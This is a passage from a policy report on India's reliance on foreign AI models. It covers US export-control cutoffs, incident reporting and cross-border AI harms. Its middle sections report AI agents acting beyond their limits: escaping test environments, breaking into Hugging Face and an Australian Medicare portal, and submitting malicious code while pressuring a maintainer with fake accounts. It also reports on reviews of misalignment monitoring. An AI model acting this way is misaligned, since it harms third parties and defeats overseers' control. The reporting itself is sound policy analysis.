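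Other Indian founders and investors took the order as an argument for home-built models. The government first asked Washington for an explanation.

### The assurance of 25 June

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, raised the matter in Washington on the sidelines of a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance. He told the news agency ANI that if India was to use American models in public services, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that American officials had explained how they would ensure that access "will not be an issue" for trusted partners.

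Krishnan was more specific with the South China Morning Post. He said American officials had told India that they would not withdraw a technology "once it is provided", and added, "I think that was an assurance." *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'* (Seth, 2026) reports these as his recollections of a conversation and cites no document. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, promised less in public. According to ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026), he called the talks too sensitive for public discussion and spoke of "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models.

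Neither man mentioned a written text in these remarks, and nothing they said shows that the United States took on a legal duty. A spoken promise can sometimes bind a state, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance its foreign minister had given about Greenland. But that minister was answering a specific Danish request on behalf of his government, and the Norwegians had a record of what he said. For the June assurance, India would have only Krishnan's paraphrase, which Helberg did not repeat. Some Indian newspapers nevertheless called the assurance a "guarantee" in their headlines.

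Even if the United States treats the assurance as binding, it covers less than India needs. Krishnan's words apply to technology "once it is provided", so Washington could keep a new model from India for months without breaking them. This happened on 26 June, the day after the assurance, when the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American and OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Indian government sources seem to have expected such limits, telling ANI on 30 June that the United States wanted to place some restrictions on AI before it became widely distributed.

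"Trusted partner" also has no published definition. Britain lost access on 12 June along with everyone else, even though it is one of America's closest allies and its AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. India could reasonably ask what more it would have to do to count as a trusted partner.

### How an export control reaches a cloud service

Congress wrote American export law mainly for things that cross a border, such as machines, chips and blueprints. A customer in Pune who uses Fable 5 receives only text from a model that stays on the supplier's server. To block her access, the Commerce Department had to treat it as an export.

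The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations. It can use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation usually requires. The bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the June order the first use of export controls on access to an AI model. He distinguishes three things such a control could cover.

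A control could cover the model's parameters. They fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but cloud customers never receive them, so the control would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. It could instead cover the model's answers, since the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled goods. Working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but a summary of a court judgment would not. Or it could cover any use of the running model, as the June letter did.

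The third reading is the hardest to defend. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the bureau said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The law firm reasons that Congress would hardly need the bill if the bureau already had that power.

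The letter's legal grounds were also narrower than its effect. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order applied to every Indian, although India is not on that list.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the best argument for the government unconvincing. The argument is that access may let some of the technology leak out through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay responds that the regulations already deal with a similar case. Engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States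 does not count as an export to the foreigner's country.

An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. A ruling against the department would help Indian users only until Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law. Doubts about the order's legality did not help them in June, because Anthropic complied within hours while publicly disagreeing. An Indian ministry should therefore assume in its planning that the United States can cut off access to a cloud model at any time, whatever the courts decide about this order.

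### Other ways in which supply has stopped

The June order's legal form was unusual, but Indian users had nearly lost access to American technology before, and one large company had lost it.

| Case | Who decided | Who was shut out | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on AI chips, January 2025 | US Commerce Department | Most countries, including India, above a set number of chips | The department announced the repeal in May 2025, before the limits took effect |
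| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Microsoft, after European Union sanctions | One Indian oil refiner | Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its services the same month |
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Everyone except selected organisations | Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Foreign nationals by order, everyone in practice | The department lifted the order after 18 days |
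| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Everyone except a small group of partners | The government cleared a broad release in July |

The Biden administration issued the chip rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days. It sorted countries into tiers and capped how many advanced chips most of them could import. India was in the middle tier and faced a cap, while close allies such as Britain and Japan did not. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced models. The Trump administration repealed it, saying it "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review notes, and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described the possibilities at the time, including a stricter worldwide licensing system and a series of separate deals with governments.

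A limit on chips takes effect more slowly than a cut in cloud access. India would have kept its existing chips, but a data centre planned for 2027 would have been smaller or delayed. The June order removed a working service overnight but left no lasting shortage. A government that prepares for only one of these risks will spend its money badly, because a stock of chips does not replace a closed model, and a second cloud supplier does not help a country that cannot import chips.

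Nayara Energy runs a large refinery in Gujarat, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns almost half of it. When the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara in July 2025, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and messaging. Neither India nor the United States had imposed those sanctions, but Microsoft, an American company, also does business in Europe and has to consider European law. The American assurance of 2026 would not have helped Nayara, because the American government had not ordered the suspension. The case concerned office software, but an AI model on Microsoft's cloud would be exposed to the same risk.

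Selective release is less visible because the customers never had the product. The Wire cites an early June report by NDTV Profit that India had joined a select group of countries with access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's own announcement of the expansion did not mention India. Even a short delay matters for a model that finds weaknesses in software. An American bank that gets the model in April can repair its systems in May, while an Indian bank running the same software waits, and attackers may learn of the weakness from the American repair. Late access could then do more harm than a cut like the one in June, and nobody would record it as an interruption.

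### Licensing without published rules

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary review in which developers give government agencies up to 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it. Which models qualify depends on a classified test of hacking ability. The executive order does not impose formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and it includes a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence.

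Events made the review look less voluntary. OpenAI said that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request and had told officials which partners would take part. Those partners appeared to be a small set of American companies, according to *What Should Be Done* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the American right. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the American left, argues that the administration's steps, though none created a licensing regime alone, together amount to one because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

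The administration finished the framework for these reviews in August and kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. The administration had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles represent one person's opinion. His open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

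The answer to the second question determines whether India's safety institute could test an American model before release. If the framework forbids this, a developer would have to refuse even if it were willing to help. A formal licensing system would at least have conditions that Indian officials could read, and perhaps a way to apply for an exception. Under the present arrangement, India might learn that a model needs American approval only when the model doesn't become available in India.

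### An access audit with invented numbers

An organisation can estimate in advance how much it would lose if its access to a foreign model were cut off. In an example with invented figures, an Indian payments company uses a foreign model to answer customers and detect fraud, and this service is worth 10 million rupees a day. The model becomes unavailable for 19 days, roughly as long as Fable 5 was. A substitute model provides 85 percent of the value once it is running, so the company loses 1.5 million rupees for each day it uses the substitute.

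The loss is the full daily value for each day without service, plus 1.5 million rupees for each remaining day. If the company needs five days to switch, it loses 50 million rupees in those days and 21 million over the remaining 14, for a total of 71 million. If it can switch in one day, it loses 10 million that day and 27 million over the remaining 18, for a total of 37 million.

| Invented case | Days without service | Days on a substitute | Loss in millions of rupees |
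| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No substitute | 19 | 0 | 190 |
| Switch in five days | 5 | 14 | 71 |
| Switch in one day | 1 | 18 | 37 |
| Switch in one day, but the substitute uses the same model | 6 | 13 | 79.5 |

Switching in one day instead of five saves 34 million rupees per cut. If the company expects one such cut every five years, it should be willing to pay up to 6.8 million a year for the contracts, staff and drills that make the faster switch possible. The saving is the same whether the cut lasts 19 days or 90, since it comes from the first five days. In a long cut, the quality of the substitute matters more. If the substitute provides 60 percent of the original value instead of 85, even a one-day switch would cost 82 million over the 19 days, more than a five-day switch to the better substitute. A company that serves customers in Tamil or Odia has to measure the substitute's quality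 in those languages, because a model that works well in English may work badly in them.

The last row of the table shows how an audit can fail. The company has bought its substitute from an Indian supplier and expects to switch in a day, but on the first day it discovers that the supplier's product sends its requests to the same American model. Finding and connecting a real alternative takes five more days. The company loses 79.5 million rupees, more than a competitor that had prepared nothing and took five days to switch. If no real alternative exists, it loses the full 190 million.

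Such dependence is easy to miss because software can call a model through another company's tool, adopt a developer's newest model automatically, or refer to a model by a different name. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advises companies to check how their own and their suppliers' systems route requests, and what those systems do when a model fails. The law firm also warns that switching models may need its own review, since contracts or rules on customer data may not allow the substitute. For an Indian bank, that review could easily take longer than the technical work.

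A useful audit would therefore go through these steps:

1. List each service that uses AI and estimate what a day without it costs.
2. Make each supplier state in writing which models its product uses, and ask the same about the supplier's own suppliers.
3. For the main model and the substitute, list every company and government that could stop it.
4. Get legal and regulatory approval for the substitute in advance.
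5. Switch over for a day, time it, and measure how well the substitute does the work.

The third step would have shown a weakness in the easiest response to the June order, which was to switch from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Switching worked because the order covered only two models. An order against Anthropic as a whole, or against all American frontier models, would have cut off access to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

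A ministry auditing a whole country cannot simply add up the estimates of individual organisations, because many of them may plan to move to the same substitute. If a hundred hospitals and banks do, the supplier may have far too little computing power to serve them all at once, even if each plan would work on its own. The ministry would have to ask the supplier how much extra demand it could serve in the first week and which customers it would serve first.

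### Whether a short cut is worth worrying about

Defenders of Washington's action reply that the system worked. Officials learned of a possible danger, suspended access to the model within a day or so, had the developer fix it, and restored access in less than three weeks. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software threatens Indian power grids and banks as much as American ones, and India could not have stopped it. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said, consulting foreign governments first would have left Indian systems exposed in the meantime.

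Much of this is right, and few of the government's critics dispute the need for a power to stop releases. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, which deeply distrusts the Trump administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. If the Indian government wants dangerous models tested before release, it can hardly object when the only government able to stop such a release does so.

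But the June order was a poor example of a safety recall. It barred foreigners and allowed Americans, although an American criminal could use the same jailbreak as a foreign one. The government restricted access by nationality because export law let it do so. The danger gave no reason to treat an Indian hospital differently from an American one. Because Anthropic could not check nationality, the order in practice applied equally to everyone.

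That accident probably also kept the cut short, because American companies lost the models too and wanted them back. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and did not want investors to fear that the government might switch off its products. Rozenshtein argues that the government also had reason to settle, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. India benefited from this pressure, though it applied little of it.

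A later cut might not affect Americans. Greenberg Traurig already tells companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build reliable checks, the US government could bar all foreigners, or the citizens of one country, without disrupting American customers. The developer would still lose foreign revenue, and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* predicts that few foreign businesses will depend heavily on models they could lose overnight. These losses give Washington some reason to avoid cutting off a market as large as India's, but less reason to avoid cutting off Kenya's. An Indian audit could therefore reasonably start with a 19-day loss of access, but a careful one would also test a 90-day loss and a cut that doesn't affect Americans.

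The United States could offer some protections with little loss of safety. It could tell affected governments the reason for an order in confidence, let hospitals and power companies keep a restricted version of the model, and apply a safety recall to everyone regardless of nationality. India could ask for these protections in writing without waiting for a treaty on access. Advance notice would be the most useful, where the danger allows it. In the invented example, four days' warning would save the slow company 34 million rupees, so that it lost no more than the fast one.

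## Judging the dangers of models built and tested abroad

A foreign model can harm India even when it is working normally and nobody in India uses it. A criminal abroad can use it to attack an Indian bank, or the model can break into an Indian government website during a test in California. Indian officials then have to judge a danger that a foreign company created, but almost everyone who has examined the model either works for that company or needed its permission.

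### How harm crosses a border

Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* says that a group the company believed to be working for the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world. A few of the break-ins succeeded, and Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The model was American, the attackers were probably Chinese and the victims were in several countries, so no government had authority over everyone involved. Anthropic was best placed to connect the attacks because they all ran through its accounts.

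The evidence about biological and chemical weapons concerns failed safeguards, not attacks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own models, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its filters in this area went unnoticed for eleven months. The company raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons, though not above "low". Users in every country where the model is sold could exploit a gap like this.

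Waslekar and colleagues argue that terrorists will no longer need to cross India's borders once AI can help them make such weapons. They add that dense cities and limited rural health services would let an engineered disease spread quickly. The first point is weaker than the second because, although a model can supply knowledge from anywhere, someone still has to obtain the materials and handle them safely.

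AI agents can cause harm without a human attacker. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps on its own, such as by searching the web and running programs. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* describes how OpenAI agents left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

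Similar incidents occurred at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten test runs while testing the hacking skills of several models with internet access. The news agency AAP attributes seventeen of them to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

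*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. One of its agents had broken into a government system in Australia.

### The Medicare breach

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, as instructed. After failing to get unpublished data from another public body, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and took both public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI used the agent only internally, without the safeguards of its public products.

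| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
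| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute have learned of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has told the public | 97 |

The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three government systems besides the portal might have been compromised. Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late notice.

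OpenAI accounted for most of the delay, but a reporting deadline would have removed only part of it. For up to 54 days, the company apparently did not know what its agent had done, until it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling anyone in Australia. A law requiring prompt notice after discovery would have shortened this second period. To shorten the first, a government would have to make developers monitor their agents as they run, a much more intrusive requirement.

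The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but did not help staff recognise a novel incident. The reviewers called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". They recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, a weaker step than the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) suggests. Ministers do plan a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", with legislation to follow in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

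No Australian rule about buying or using AI could have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had not released the model and nobody in Australia had bought or used it.

### Who would tell India

India's reporting rule looks strict on paper. Since 2022, CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, has required companies and public bodies to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. Its explanatory notes extend this duty to foreign companies that serve Indian users. If a similar break-in had happened at an Indian ministry, the rule, read literally, would have required OpenAI to report it by about 12 August, four weeks before it wrote to the Australian government.

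A developer could argue that the rule does not apply to it. CERT-In wrote the rule mainly for the victims of attacks and the companies whose services carry them, and an internal research agent is not a service to Indian users. The developer might also expect no penalty for failing to report, since the victim may never discover the break-in. The victim's duty to report has the same weakness. Services Australia had noticed nothing for 83 days, and an Indian ministry in its place would have had nothing to report.

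California's incident law would probably not have applied, because it counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules by Gomez and others, which found that neither requires near misses to be reported or allows related incidents to be added together when each is too small to count. One agent could therefore enter the computer systems of twenty ministries in twenty countries without reaching the threshold.

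The gap is common among countries in India's position. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in the twenty jurisdictions they studied mostly run through channels built for other purposes. The duties fall on those the older rules already covered, usually the organisation using an AI system and not the developer. The American government could pass on a warning if it had one. CERT-In and its American counterpart have had a memorandum on sharing information since 2011, but it promises cooperation without setting a deadline.

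India would most likely hear from the developer, whenever the developer chose, through whatever address its staff could find. Australia was a close American ally and a member of the network of AI safety institutes, and its prime minister could take the matter up with Altman. Kenya has only one of these advantages, its membership of the network. An incident-notice treaty would give both India and Kenya a firmer claim to be told. Services Australia lost almost 36 hours because nobody was reading the inbox. To avoid a similar delay before any treaty exists, India could publish a single contact for AI developers, staff it day and night, and decide in advance who gets the call.

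### The surge in software flaws

AI is also helping people find flaws in ordinary software faster. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025.

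A flaw that a defender finds and repairs makes everyone safer, so a high count is partly good news. But repair is slower than discovery. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year (*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, Krebs on Security, October 2026). Volunteers and small firms cannot keep that pace. A review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its models counted 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent had been repaired (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026).

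Even a finished repair protects nobody until the user installs it. A hypothetical Indian bank whose software accounts for 5 percent of the new flaws would face 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day. At the usual rate, attackers would exploit about 70 of them. The bank's staff might be unable to test all 5,000 repairs before installing them, but installing them untested could stop its payments. The bank would therefore have to guess which flaws attackers will exploit. In its July 2025 audit guidelines, CERT-In asks auditors to rate a flaw by its likelihood of exploitation as well as its severity, which fits this problem fairly well.

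India depends unusually heavily on a few shared systems. More than a billion people have a number from Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, and UPI, the instant payment system, handles over 20 billion transactions a month. In July 2024, ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, a company that runs banking software for small lenders. The operator of the payment network cut C-Edge off to protect everyone else, and customers of about 300 small banks could not make payments until the next day, Reuters reported. Nobody attributed the attack to AI, but the banks were cut off through no mistake of their own, and most could not have fixed the supplier's software even if they had known about the weakness.

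The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has told banks since 2016 to report unusual cyber incidents within two to six hours. In August 2025 an expert committee it appointed proposed that financial firms also report failures of their AI systems. The committee's survey of 612 banks and other financial firms found that only about a fifth were using or developing AI. The surge in flaws reaches the other four-fifths just as easily, because attackers can use AI against banks that don't use it themselves. Rules about how banks use AI would therefore miss much of the problem. The Reserve Bank would do better to focus on shared suppliers like C-Edge, where one well-staffed team can protect hundreds of lenders.

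### Why a host country may take too little care

Developers and host countries could prevent some of these dangers at the source, but they pay for precautions while most of the benefit goes abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution costs $4 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion global loss by one percentage point. The expected benefit to the world is one percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the precaution is well worth taking.

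The host country pays the $4 billion. If it would bear 26 percent of the loss, roughly the American share of world output, its own expected benefit is $2.6 billion. A government that counts only the benefit to its own citizens would decline, although the world would be $6 billion better off if it accepted.

| Who decides, and what they count | Expected benefit | Benefit minus the $4 billion cost |
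| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole world, all losses | $10 billion | +$6 billion |
| The host, its own 26 percent | $2.6 billion | −$1.4 billion |
| The host, if its companies also compensate foreigners for a seventh of their losses | about $3.7 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| The host, if it would also lose $150 billion in foreign sales | $4.1 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| India paying alone, with 4 percent of the loss | $0.4 billion | −$3.6 billion |

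The host will take any precaution with these effects that costs less than $2.6 billion, even without a treaty or foreign pressure. It neglects those that cost between $2.6 billion and $10 billion. So it probably does basic testing but neglects more expensive measures, such as delaying a model for months.

Liability would close the gap if developers had to compensate every victim in full, but victims abroad rarely get that. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, an American judge sent the claims against the chemical company Union Carbide to India's courts. The Indian government sought $3.3 billion and settled for $470 million, about a seventh. In the third row of the table, which uses that fraction, the host still declines. Liability is also limited by what a developer can pay. Liability alone would make the $4 billion worthwhile only for a company with at least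 $400 billion to lose, and the company's share price would probably collapse in the same disaster it had to pay for.

Reputation can do more, because a developer that expects to lose foreign customers after a disaster has its own reason to avoid one. In the example, a loss of $140 billion in sales is enough to make the host indifferent. Some evidence suggests that companies do respond. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. They did so without an order from a foreign government. California also sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026), so a developer can face a lawsuit at home for harms that people abroad also fear.

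Rivalry with China, however, discourages delay. If Washington believes that a delay would let a Chinese developer overtake an American one, it adds that loss to the $4 billion. The same calculation can lead to too much caution as well as too little. When the United States barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 in June, users abroad bore part of the loss, and it had no reason to count their share.

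Measuring the loss in money also understates India's stake. India produces about 4 percent of the world's output but has nearly 18 percent of its people. If a pandemic killed the same fraction of every country's population, almost one in five of the dead would be Indian.

### What outsiders can confirm

Nobody has a real figure for the one percentage point in the example. To estimate it, a government would need to know how likely a model is to cause a disaster and how much each safeguard helps. The fullest public evidence on both comes from the companies that build the models.

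In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They describe the review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

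METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to the models' safeguards and training. METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

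An Indian official could easily misread this finding as a general assurance of safety. A model that is safe because it cannot do much harm becomes less safe as its abilities improve, so the finding will soon be out of date. An official who read only the public report would also have rated the monitoring more highly than the reviewers did.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, in November, which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October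 2026* (2026). The company said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason, and also a safety reason if faster progress is itself dangerous. But a reader in New Delhi must still trust METR, which had to accept Anthropic's terms.

Even limited outside review can bring missed incidents to light. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In August, while collecting material for METR, an outside reviewer, its staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious, and notified everyone affected, at least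 seven months after the January incident.

Even with access to all of Anthropic's files, India's safety institute would still have difficulty judging how dangerous a model is. Cotra argues that companies do not yet make standard claims about safety that an auditor could prove or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A developer can report good scores on tests of a model's behaviour, but training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests.

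### Extreme risks and everyday harms in India

Indian experts disagree about how much of this deserves the government's attention. Waslekar and colleagues want extreme risks treated as a matter of national security. They propose a unit within the National Security Council to monitor these risks, exercises on AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks, and a national security impact report for every model that India builds or imports. Some Indian commentators argue that people have learned to manage every dangerous technology since fire. Waslekar and colleagues disagree, citing Chernobyl, Fukushima and Covid-19 as disasters that rich and technically advanced countries failed to prevent or contain.

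Narayanan and other researchers interviewed for the same paper would start with harms such as bias, fraud and exclusion, which are better documented. The home ministry told parliament that Indians lost about 228 billion rupees ($2.7 billion) to cyber fraud in 2024, roughly three times as much as the year before. In Telangana, a state government system that matched records to find ineligible households helped remove families from the food ration lists. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that thousands of those families had been eligible. No frontier model was involved, and India could fix such a system without asking anyone abroad.

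The hypothetical precaution gives this side a strong argument. Its expected value to India would be a one-time $0.4 billion. A programme that cut cyber fraud by 15 percent would save the same amount every year, and the Indian government can start one by itself, whereas it cannot make a developer in San Francisco delay a model. The best reply is that deaths in a pandemic, unlike fraud losses, cannot be reversed. A government also has to prepare for extreme harms before there is a record of them.

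The quarrel between researchers on bias and researchers on bioweapons matters less because they mostly do not need the same money. The government's original plan for the IndiaAI Mission, its main AI programme, allocated about 45.6 billion of 103.7 billion rupees to compute and about 205 million, or 0.2 percent of the total, to "safe and trusted AI", which includes work on bias and on auditing algorithms. Doubling the smaller allocation would take less than half a percent of the compute budget. If the two groups are competing for the 205 million rupees, both have a better case for seeking money from the rest of the budget.

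Staff are scarcer, but much of their work serves both purposes. A team that tests whether a model's safeguards hold in Tamil can ask it about both poisons and loan scams. Engineers who repair a payment system keep out both thieves and foreign intelligence services, and better disease surveillance helps with any outbreak, engineered or ordinary. Specialists, however, are not interchangeable. Someone with the clearance and training to judge a biological threat is no use for interviewing families who lost their rations, and vice versa.

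A proposal competes with other work when it uses up general staff, as the impact reports could. If each report took two officials a month to complete, covering the 107 notable models that the UN panel counted for 2025 would occupy about 18 people all year. The proposal as written covers every model, and Hugging Face alone hosts well over a million that anyone in India can download. Requiring reports only for models above a capability threshold would let a small unit manage the work.

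The choice of institution may divide the two sides more than the budget does. The National Security Council works in secret, as it must when it studies how an enemy might attack. People who study bias and surveillance need published data and officials who answer questions, and security agencies cause some of the harms they study. If the council kept the incident reports secret, researchers in India would learn little from their government, just as the government now learns little from AI companies in San Francisco.

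## Estimating the effect on jobs, export income and tax

India could lose income to foreign AI even if nobody cut off its access and no model broke into its computers. Indian software exporters sell the time of people who write programs, run computer systems and keep accounts for foreign clients, and AI models now do part of that work. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, expects a "profound transition" in the industry (*Technology Services Reimagination Ahead*, 2026).

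### What India earns from office and software work

India exported software services worth $221.4 billion in the year to March 2026, 8.2 percent more than the year before, according to the central bank's annual survey. Only 2,363 of the 7,569 companies contacted replied, but they account for about 89 percent of the estimated total (Business Standard, *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 billion in 2025-26*, 2026). Sales by Indian companies' foreign affiliates bring the total to $239.3 billion, and American customers buy 54.1 percent of the exports (IANS, *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn*, 2026).

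Nasscom, the industry association, counts more widely. Its *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) puts exports at $246 billion and total revenue, which includes hardware and sales within India, at $315 billion. Nine months later the press quoted a Nasscom figure of $264.4 billion for the same year's exports. Nasscom estimated the first figure before the year ended, so a revision may explain part of the difference. Even the lowest of these totals is more than India spends on imported crude oil in a typical year.

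India's tech industry employed 5.95 million people, up from 5.82 million, according to The Core's *AI dampens tech hiring in India*. Revenue grew by 6.1 percent, but staff by only 2.3 percent. The industry employs about one in a hundred Indian workers, yet software exports are worth 5 to 6 percent of national output.

India's software services exports have been growing faster than its big IT companies, as Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) reports. Much of the difference probably comes from global capability centres, offices that foreign companies run in India for their own work. These centres pay salaries and rent in India, but most of the profit from their work belongs to the foreign parent, which can also close them. The Next Web reported that Opendoor, an American property company, shut its India office in June 2026, cutting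 about 250 jobs, and that its chief executive cited "AI-native" teams.

### How clients get a lower price

Indian IT companies have traditionally charged for hours worked. If an engineer with an AI model needs six hours for a job that used to take ten, the client asks to pay for six, or does the job in-house with the same model. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026) describes both responses. In it, the head of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized exporter, said clients wanted the same work for 25 to 30 percent less. Under a 2025 contract with the German utility E.ON, HCLTech receives nothing for the first year, and its later payments depend on efficiency gains, according to two people familiar with the agreement.

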